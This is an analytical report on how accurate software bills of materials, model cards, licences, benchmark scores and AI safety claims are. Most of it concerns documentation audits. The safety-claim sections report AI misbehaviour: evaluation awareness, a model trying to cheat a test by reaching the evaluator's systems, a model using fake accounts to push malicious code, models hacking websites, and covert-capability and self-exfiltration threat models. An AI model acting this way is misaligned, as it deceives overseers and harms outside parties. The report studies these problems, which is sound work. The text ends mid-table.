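Inaccurate SBOMs matter most when a company uses them to find known vulnerabilities. A scanning program looks up each component in a database of security flaws, and the results are less precise if the SBOM omits the component's version. In an example from Bhuiyan and colleagues, a search for version 77.0.3 of the Python package setuptools returned two vulnerabilities, while a search without a version returned six, leaving the user to work out which ones applied.

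A badly written identifier can make real vulnerabilities disappear from the results. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in container images, which bundle an application with the operating-system software it needs. The paper warns of "alleged compliance", in which an SBOM conforms to a standard but is too ambiguous for other tools to use reliably.

Most of the trouble concerned the package URL, a line of text that is supposed to identify a component in a uniform way. A simplified one for a package in the Debian operating system looks like this:

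```
pkg:deb/debian/passwd@4.13?arch=amd64&distro=bookworm
```

A Debian package's identifier gives its type, name and version, the processor it runs on and the Debian release. None of the six vendors' tools fully followed the format. Amazon's tool wrote "dpkg" instead of "deb", and no other tool in the study recognised "dpkg" as a type. Microsoft's left out the processor and the release. A scanner may need the release to tell whether a flaw applies. For example, one flaw in Debian's password software affects the bullseye release but not its successor, bookworm.

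The researchers also measured how many vulnerabilities each vendor's products found in 20 popular Debian-based containers. The containers had 261, according to Debian's security records.

| Vendor or product | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchore | 261 | 0 | 2 |
| Google | 261 | 0 | 2 |
| Trivy | 261 | 0 | 2 |
| Docker | 198 | 63 | 9 |
| Amazon | 63 | 198 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 11 | 250 | 0 |

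Microsoft's products missed 96 percent of the vulnerabilities, even though their inventory listed 3,652 packages and the true total was 3,651. Microsoft's scanner reads the container directly, so this result isn't purely a test of its SBOMs.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the SBOM by running one vendor's scanner on another vendor's SBOM. Every mismatched pair found fewer vulnerabilities than the matching tools did, and many found none. Trivy's scanner, for example, did not use the package URL. It relied on an optional text field, filled in with Trivy's own wording, and on a special entry for the operating system. Another vendor's SBOM could follow the SPDX standard and contain neither. Trivy would then report no vulnerabilities, which a user could easily mistake for a clean result.

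Bufalino and colleagues wrote a program that translates SBOMs from one tool's conventions to another's. It greatly increased the number of vulnerabilities found, in many cases to about as many as matching tools found. It couldn't restore information that was never in the file, such as the Debian release missing from Microsoft's SBOMs.

The study covers only operating-system packages, but it includes a second system, Alpine. Every vendor did badly on Alpine, and the best found 19 of 78 known vulnerabilities in the popular containers. One reason is that the tools often rely on a database that lists a package only after someone has confirmed that a flaw affects it. A scanner using this database would miss unconfirmed flaws even with a perfect SBOM.

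Accurate SBOMs can also lead to many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues generated SBOMs from lock files for 16 projects, manually checked the 113 vulnerabilities that two scanners reported, and confirmed only nine. In most of the others, the project contained a package with a known flaw but never ran the faulty code.

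## Are complete model cards accurate?

A model card can have every section filled in and still be wrong, and it is hard to say how often this happens. Several large audits have measured whether cards are complete, but far fewer studies compare the entries with outside evidence. Most of those find missing support or conflicting records, neither of which proves that an entry is false.

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019 to inform people about models they hadn't built. The developer normally writes the card, and no peer reviewer checks it.

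### How an audit scores completeness

An audit starts with a list of expected sections, such as training, evaluation and limitations. Software searches each card's headings and text for related keywords and counts a section as filled if it finds them. A section's fill rate is the share of cards in which the software counts it as filled.

Suppose tests show that the invented Heron-2 model refuses 71 percent of harmful requests in English but only 40 percent in Welsh. Its developer could write several things under the heading "Limitations":

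| Text of the section | Audit result | Is it true? | Does it help a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heron-2 refuses 71 percent of harmful requests in English and 40 percent in Welsh." | Filled | Yes | Yes |
| "Heron-2 has limitations and may generate harmful content." | Filled | Yes | Barely |
| "Heron-2 refuses harmful requests equally often in English and Welsh." | Filled | No | It misleads |
| No text | Empty | – | No |

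The vague sentence is true of almost any language model, so a user learns nothing about this one from it. The false sentence could lead a company to deploy the model in Wales without extra safeguards, yet it scores better than a blank entry.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face. About 43 percent of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The table gives the fill rates for five of the seven sections in the audit.

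| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but rarely how well it worked or where it failed. This gap was growing, because the fill rate for training was rising by 0.2 percentage points a week while the rates for limitations and evaluation were falling.

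Filled sections often lacked the information their headings described. The researchers used an automatic method to group sentences by topic and found evaluation results in only 26.9 percent of the filled evaluation sections, or about 4 percent of all cards. The method may have missed some results. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2 percent of the filled limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model for clinical diagnosis.

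Software wrote some of the sections. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched the template text of two Hugging Face tools that build a model and write part of its card. A figure computed by such a tool may be better than a developer's guess, but the filled section mainly shows which tool the developer used, not that the developer was especially concerned about the environment.

To validate their method, Liang and colleagues report that its keywords assigned a topic to 89.5 percent of the sections. This shows how often the software found a label, but not how often the label was right.

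Developers have a reason to fill in a card, accurate or not, because a detailed card may increase downloads. In one experiment, researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had short cards or none. Downloads of one batch of 16 rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 48 percent), with no significant change in a comparison group. The other batch showed no clear effect, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. The experiment didn't test false cards, but users choosing a model would usually have no way to tell a false card from an accurate one.

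### Audits from 2025 and 2026

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a card, 85.0 percent had an explicit licence and 75.2 percent had "safety-specific fields". Only 21.2 percent referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

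The audit probably overcounted safety content, because it searched for keywords and some of them are very common. Its list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks includes any word that starts with "capabilit". The list for information security includes "capabilities", and the one for environmental impact includes any word that starts with "environment". Applied literally, these lists would match the sentence "Heron-2 has strong coding capabilities and runs in any Python environment" to three safety topics. This may help explain why CBRN was the second most common safety topic, with matches for 256 of the 500 models.

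Chae and colleagues criticise the cards for broad disclaimers that don't specify what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. They propose a template for reporting observed behaviour instead, such as the share of harmful requests refused, together with the size of the test set, the date and the type of evaluator. These entries would be easier to check, but the developer would still supply them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits as a partial remedy.

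In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated topics in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65 percent covered safety evaluation, often superficially. They also counted 947 different section names across the cards they studied, including 97 for usage information, so an audit that relies on headings can easily miss a section or put it in the wrong category.

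The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of individual cards. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

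The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the figures are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the group of companies changed. There is still some evidence of a real decline. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Two members of the team scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. This is good evidence that they applied the criteria consistently, but they could agree that a company had disclosed a figure even if the figure was false. Companies could also respond to their first scores. They clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into the process.

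### Licences that conflict with their sources

Licences are among the easier entries to test because the records to check them against are public. A model's licence states what others may do with it. A permissive licence allows almost any use, while other licences forbid commercial use or require adapted versions to carry the same terms. If a developer trains a model on a dataset that forbids commercial use and then releases the model under a permissive licence, the two licences may conflict.

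Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, looked for licence conflicts at large scale. They traced datasets to the models trained on them, and models to the applications that use them, then checked the licences against a compatibility table. They repeated the check with two other sets of rules.

| Link | Number of links | Conflicts under the researchers' rules | Under EU rules | Under an earlier study's rules |
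|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

The rates differ so much largely because licences written for AI models contain restrictions that older rules do not cover. Under the researchers' rules, 84.9 percent of the conflicts between models and applications involved a model with an AI licence and an application with a permissive one. The 35.5 percent figure therefore depends on how the researchers interpreted those AI licences.

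These percentages are not error rates for model cards. For datasets and models, the researchers used the licences that developers had declared, so they tested whether two records were consistent. If a developer had declared the wrong licence for a dataset, an accurate model card could appear to conflict with it. The law is also unsettled, since US courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted data is fair use.

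Popular permissive licences such as MIT require anyone who shares the work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. In a second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) searched the files of 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with permissive labels for the licence itself. The full text was missing for 96.5 percent of the datasets and 95.8 percent of the models. Only 3.2 percent of the models had both the text and a copyright notice.

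Detection errors probably don't explain such a low figure, because the software found both items in 74.2 percent of the GitHub applications in the same study. But a missing file doesn't make the label false, since the developer may have intended to offer the model under the MIT licence and left out the text. The audit shows that a user often can't confirm the permission from the files, which is a serious problem for a company that needs to prove its legal rights.

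### Parent models and benchmark scores

Many developers start with an existing model, called the parent or base model, and train it further. Hugging Face has an optional field for the parent's name but doesn't verify what developers enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of models on the site have no documented parent.

For open-weight models, which anyone can download, researchers can directly test whether a model was built from its stated parent. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and further training usually leaves traces of the parent's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir sampled the weights of 15 models whose developers had documented their origins and compared them with the weights of eight possible parents. Of the 120 pairs, 13 matched a model with its actual parent. The method identified all 13 and did not wrongly match any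 of the other 107.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) used a different measure of similarity between weights and correctly sorted ten public models into three related to LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated to it. Samples this small can make a method look more accurate than it is. A method that is right 80 percent of the time would get 13 out of 13 about one time in 18.

Both studies test the detection method and do not measure how often model cards state false parents. Measuring that would require running the method on a large random sample of cards. Even then, the method would miss some kinds of influence. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one without copying any weights. Thakur and Khoury's test is designed to separate distilled models from true descendants. Chae and colleagues worry about this kind of undisclosed influence because a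 distilled model may inherit the other model's safety behaviour.

Outsiders often lack the details they need to check a benchmark score by running the test again. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. These settings include the prompt template and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

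For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

Two different scores for the same model can both be accurate. Suppose the developer reports that Heron-2 refuses 71 percent of harmful requests, and a university using a different prompt reports 60 percent. Each can be an accurate report of its own test. The rare cases with several reports may also be unusual, since researchers may choose to repeat tests that are popular or disputed. Disagreements between reports therefore don't show that half of all scores are false. A fair test of a reported score would be to rerun the same model version several times with the original settings, then check whether the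 score falls within the normal variation.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that 22 copied some or all of their scores for other models from earlier reports. Eight reran the comparison models under one setup, and eight included an evaluation by a third party. A copied error can therefore appear in several reports and look independently confirmed.

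### Why accuracy studies are rare

A program can check tens of thousands of model cards for completeness because it needs only the cards. Checking accuracy requires a second source for each entry, and for many entries only the developer has one. Outsiders can inspect an open model's licence files and weights, but usually not its training data, the electricity bills for its training run or unpublished results from internal safety tests. For a closed model, they can't inspect the weights either.

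These hidden facts are also the ones that companies disclose least. In the 2025 Transparency Index, companies averaged 9.2 out of 34 points for information about the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Mistral and Midjourney earned none. In such cases, an accuracy study often has no entry to test.

Even when the evidence is public, checking it is slow. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a panel of language models look for factual errors in 48 cards. They didn't verify the errors the panel reported, explaining that this would have required specialist knowledge and extensive manual work on the documented models' files. Large audits cover hundreds or thousands of cards, so the same work would take far more effort.

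### Language models as graders

Language models make grading cards cheaper, but they don't give the grader better evidence. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for public documents about a model. Three language models then label the information on each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Grading 50 models cost less than $3.

A vote among the three graders can correct a misreading by one of them, but not a falsehood in the document they all read. If Heron-2's developer published a long, specific account of a safety test that never took place, the graders could reasonably label it "detailed".

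Grades also depend heavily on the criteria. Mamirov and colleagues rated xAI's documentation about 80 percent complete, while the Transparency Index gave the company 14 out of 100. These scores don't necessarily conflict, because Mamirov and colleagues give 45 percent of the total to safety evaluation and critical risks, whereas many of the Index's questions concern training resources and the company's conduct. The scores may also cover different xAI models. A buyer who saw only one of them could be badly misled.

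Language models are more useful for finding documents that people have overlooked. The Transparency Index used an AI agent alongside a manual search for six companies. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight indicators. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so researchers reviewed everything it found.

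### Language models as writers

Early attempts to write model cards automatically did badly on facts. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) found that language models answered questions about 25 models poorly, and did even worse when the researchers considered factual details. The system in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) wrote longer cards than people did, but its developers left reducing invented content to future work.

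Newer models still add unsupported statements, even when asked only to rearrange existing text. Toma and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to move the content of 48 detailed cards into a standard template without adding anything. They compared the results with the originals by hand and found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 subsections (10.2 percent).

The additions were most common under intended users and ethical considerations, affecting 15 cards in each section. The model often expanded a short list of users into "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In ten cards it copied the template's own instructions into the ethics section. In the DeepSeek-V2-Chat card, it added broad claims about safety practices. An audit that counts filled sections could reward all of these mistakes.

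The researchers then had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write cards for the same 48 models from their files and papers. It had to cite a source for every fact and write "Insufficient information" where the sources lacked the information. Two language models checked each section against the sources, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the cards and one to three wrong sections in each of the other 22.

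About 60 percent of the reported errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23 percent were claims that the sources didn't support. One card, for example, included a language specialisation inferred from the model's name. Most of the rest were citations that the judges couldn't verify, sometimes because the researchers had removed or shortened files in formats that some judges couldn't read.

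These results are encouraging, but they probably don't capture every error. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cards and was also one of the judges, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. The judges were also given only the files that a card cited, so they could miss a contradiction in another file.

Sometimes the sources conflicted. The paper for the speech model Whisper describes an audio input with 80 channels, but the configuration file for the version in the study specifies 128. The generated card gave 80 and cited the paper. A person writing the card could easily make the same mistake. If a developer's paper overstated a safety score, an automatic writer could copy it, and a judge checking it against the same paper would mark it correct.

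In 2022 a Hugging Face employee took about 40 minutes to write each detailed card for the download experiment. A program can now fill in the same sections on request, so a complete card is no longer good evidence that anyone spent time examining the model.

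## How can a well-documented safety claim be false?

A safety claim is a conclusion about how an AI system will behave. It can be false even when the evidence is real and every value in the record supporting it is correct.

Suppose the developer of Heron-2 adds a field to its record with the claim "Heron-2 is safe to offer to the public". The other entries are true. The evaluator ran the test on September 14, the model refused 710 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the link leads to the genuine transcripts. The claim could still be false for four reasons.

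| What went wrong | Field that looks correct | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The record is out of date | date: 2026-09-14 | The developer retrained the model in October, and it now refuses only half of harmful requests |
| The test measures something else | test: harmful-requests-v1 | The model refuses more often when it suspects a test |
| Relevant evidence is missing | evidence: a link to the transcripts | A second test, in Welsh, found a refusal rate of 40 percent |
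| The conclusion doesn't follow | refusal_rate: 0.71 | The model complied with 290 harmful requests |

### The record is out of date

In Paul and Nandy's example, a model card reports a hallucination rate of 3 percent, meaning that 3 percent of the model's answers contain made-up information. If the rate in everyday use later rises to 9 percent, the card still reports 3 percent, which remains a valid number for that field and the true result of the original test.

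The hallucination rate can rise even if nobody changes the model. In a second example from the same paper, a company runs a financial advice chatbot that looks up passages in documents before it answers. The company assesses the system at launch. Three weeks later, it rebuilds the search index with updated documents, and the hallucination rate on financial questions rises from 4 to 9 percent. At 10,000 such questions a day, that would mean 500 more hallucinated answers daily. A hash of the model's weights would still match the one in the record, because the weights have not changed.

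The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and Paul and Nandy argue that rebuilding the index wouldn't count as one. Both of their examples are illustrations, not measurements from a deployed system.

A safety rating can go out of date. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against ethics or its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A buyer's file that still contained the February rating would quote Anthropic accurately and use a rating the schema permits, but it would not reflect the company's current view.

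The February report's claim about automated research was also limited to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the claim therefore did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who looked up "Anthropic" in a table of risk ratings could easily miss that restriction.

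An expiry date would help, but a schema can't enforce it because a validator has no access to today's date. The validator can reject a record with no expiry date but must accept one that expired last year. A separate program could check the expiry date against the current date, but a one-year limit would still miss an index that someone rebuilt after three weeks.

Paul and Nandy's pipeline also checks for events by comparing a hash of the chatbot's current documents with the hash from the last assessment. If the documents have changed, the pipeline requests a new assessment. The hash doesn't show whether the answers got worse, so somebody still has to run the test again.

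Aviation has had rules of this kind for years. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that companies use when they certify aircraft software. A company that changes an approved tool must requalify it, and an impact analysis determines how much of the work the company has to repeat. If only the tool's environment changes, the approval lapses unless the company demonstrates that the new environment is equivalent to the old one.

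Zietsman argues that AI governance documents stay in force indefinitely unless somebody objects. Mavračić's Policy Cards partly fix this, since they have an expiry date and a review schedule, but they are a prototype that no law requires.

### The test measures something else

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model edits a project's code, and automatic tests check whether the edit fixes the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

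Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, and remembered answers raise it. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems without having seen the answers. The tests reject 10 of its correct solutions, but it passes 15 other problems because it remembers the published answers, so it scores 65 percent. The developer has counted correctly, and the benchmark's name and the score would both pass validation, but 65 percent isn't the share of new problems that the model can solve.

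How much this matters for safety depends on the claim. Memorized answers can make an unreliable coding assistant look dependable. Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is, which is more worrying if a developer argues that the model is too weak to do something dangerous.

In an extreme case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking ability so that no model could solve it. A score of zero would have been accurate, but it would not have been evidence that the model lacked the skill. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage. It treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

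A test can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Low scores on such tests can support a claim that a model isn't capable of a task, but once a model does well on all of them, the developer has to rely on other evidence. Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low", though the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction.

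Another problem with tests of a model's behaviour is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as it should when it has a chance to misbehave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

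The 96 percent figure doesn't mean that the model misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. A model can consider the possibility of a test and then act exactly as it would have anyway. But if suspicion does change its behaviour, the test result can be badly misleading. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, *a* its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and *b* its rate when it doesn't. Then:

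overall rate of bad behaviour = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases, evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.8 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of ordinary conversations, its rate in use will be about 18 percent. The evaluators can't detect this gap from their overall result, because a model that misbehaves 1.8 percent of the time in every situation would produce the same number. The record would name the test correctly in both cases.

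Anthropic also measures evaluation awareness. Investigators review test transcripts using interpretability tools, which give partial access to a model's internal processing. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. These figures can't be compared directly with AISI's 96 percent, because they come from different tests and require more than the model considering that it might be in a test.

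cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company with making a serious effort to measure the problem. The post's complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without that, a reader who knows the 43 percent figure still can't tell how much to adjust the test results.

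During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Users can expect the same improvement if training explains it, but may not get any if awareness does.

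### Relevant evidence is missing or underweighted

Sometimes the developer doesn't know about the missing evidence either. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). When the company discovered the gap, it revised the safety verdict it had given itself in February. A "safeguards" field that listed the filters would have looked correct because the filters existed, but it wouldn't have shown which conversations bypassed them.

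In other cases the developer has the evidence, but it is unclear how much weight it deserves. METR raised this issue about another part of the same August report, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from other causes such as more computing power.

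*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in the public version of the report, acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, in which Brinsa says Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

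METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It disagrees about how close the models were to the early warning threshold, and finds it plausible that they had already crossed it.

This can happen without dishonesty. An estimate of 1.97 can accurately be reported as below 2, but that report leaves out the uncertainty a reader needs. If the estimate's error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46 percent chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, though not to zero. A field such as "threshold_crossed: false" would pass validation but hide how close the judgement was, because it allows only yes or no.

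METR's companion study estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This supports METR's concern but doesn't prove that the August statement was false, because the report covered events only up to July 15 and the acceleration may have grown afterwards. The study also uses a different baseline from the policy, which specifies the fastest earlier rate. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, as Brinsa notes is possible, the increase would look larger against the study's baseline than against the policy's.

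The estimate is also very uncertain. In METR's main analysis, scores on a composite index of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR also relied on evidence that it couldn't publish.

Anthropic has accepted much of the companion study. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland wrote to a UK parliamentary committee on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's findings on acceleration (White, 2026). The letter doesn't address METR's criticism of the August report. Cotra notes that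 Anthropic had said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Readers of the companion study face a similar gap in the evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers accelerate. White concedes that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

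### The conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence

Industries such as nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides an overall claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims (called goals), the reasoning that connects smaller goals to a larger one (strategies), evidence (solutions), context and assumptions.

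A small safety case for Heron-2, written as an outline instead of a diagram, might look like this:

```
G1  Goal: Heron-2 is safe to offer to the public
    C1  Context: chat in English, September 2026 build
    S1  Strategy: show that the model or a monitor stops
        harmful answers
        G2  Goal: Heron-2 refuses most harmful requests
            Sn1  Solution: refused 710 of 1,000
        G3  Goal: the monitor blocks most of the rest
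            A1   Assumption: users write like the testers
            Sn2  Solution: blocked 261 of the other 290
```

If the developer stores this argument as data, each goal can have a "supported_by" field that lists the labels of the entries beneath it. A program can then follow these links to check whether G3 has evidence and whether every label refers to an existing entry. It can also detect a circular argument, because the links from a goal in the circle lead back to that goal.

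| Question about the safety case | Can a program answer it from the links? |
|---|---|
| Does every goal lead to some evidence? | Yes |
| Does every label refer to an existing entry? | Yes |
| Does any goal end up supporting itself? | Yes, if the author recorded every link |
| Do users write like the testers? | No |
| Is it safe enough to stop 97.1 percent of harmful requests? | No |

The last figure is correct, since the model and the monitor together stopped 971 of the 1,000 requests. But whether the 29 harmful answers that got through are acceptable depends on what they contain. The product may be fine if they are rude jokes, but it isn't if they are working instructions for a weapon. The "supported_by" field is the same in both cases.

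Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, evidence must demonstrate the property it is cited for, and someone other than its author must be able to review it. Zietsman gives the instruction "review outputs before accepting them" as an example of a safeguard that is present but inadequate, because it doesn't specify what the reviewer should look for. In a companion study, Zietsman found that 37 percent of AI governance documents fell below a threshold for structural quality. The threshold concerns how well the documents were built, so an argument in the other 63 percent could still rest on a false premise.

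METR (2026) reviewed a real argument of this kind in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do. METR judged that the survey was little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could affect the answers. METR had also found in earlier research that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys.

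Even with perfect questions, a survey of 16 people can't rule out much. If everyone in a random sample of 16 answers no, up to about 17 percent of the wider group could still answer yes, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Correcting this ordinary record error would matter little here, since 15 answers of no would raise the limit only to about 18 percent. A field for the number of respondents would correctly contain 16, but a validator couldn't determine from it whether 16 was enough.

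METR also found a gap in the reasoning that more survey responses wouldn't have closed. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI might speed up research considerably before it can do all of it, and that could also contribute to the danger.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed without that evidence. A poor argument can have a true conclusion, but a reader who had only the February report had no good way to know that this one did.

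Anthropic's August report contains a more elaborate argument about misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. It divides the risk into three types: misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each type, the risk is a product of three factors:

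risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. A program could confirm that the report discusses all three types and all three factors, but that check would not measure the factors.

One of the premises is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is false, many of its other claims fail too. The evidence comes largely from tests in which models were bad at hiding what they were doing. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide its ability, so the tests are fully convincing only if the premise is already true. A program that follows links would find test results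 beneath the claim and would not report the circularity. Mowshowitz thinks the premise is probably true for now and finds some reassurance in evidence from inside the models, which doesn't depend on what they write.

Another premise is that the company has considered the right dangers. The report lists eight, including a model that plants hidden weaknesses in code and one that copies itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but insufficient, since showing that eight dangers are unlikely doesn't rule out a ninth. Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review that it began after a security failure at OpenAI.

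## How much should a pass raise confidence?

A pass is evidence that a record is true if the check rejects false records more often than true ones, though false records can also pass. How much a pass should raise confidence depends on the share of all records that are false (*p*), the share of false records that the check rejects (the catch rate, *c*) and the share of true records that it rejects (the false alarm rate, *f*).

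### The chance that a passed record is false

Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 records, of which 200 are false. A check rejects 30 percent of the false ones. It also rejects 5 percent of the true ones, perhaps because some honest developers typed "71 percent" where the schema requires 0.71. That leaves 140 false records and 760 true ones, so 140 of the 900 passed records are false, or 15.6 percent. In general:

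P(false | pass) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all records that are false and pass. The bottom is that share plus the share that are true and pass. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, each with 200 false records in 1,000.

| Invented case | *c* | *f* | False records that pass | True records that pass | Chance that a passed record is false |
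|---|---|---|---|---|---|
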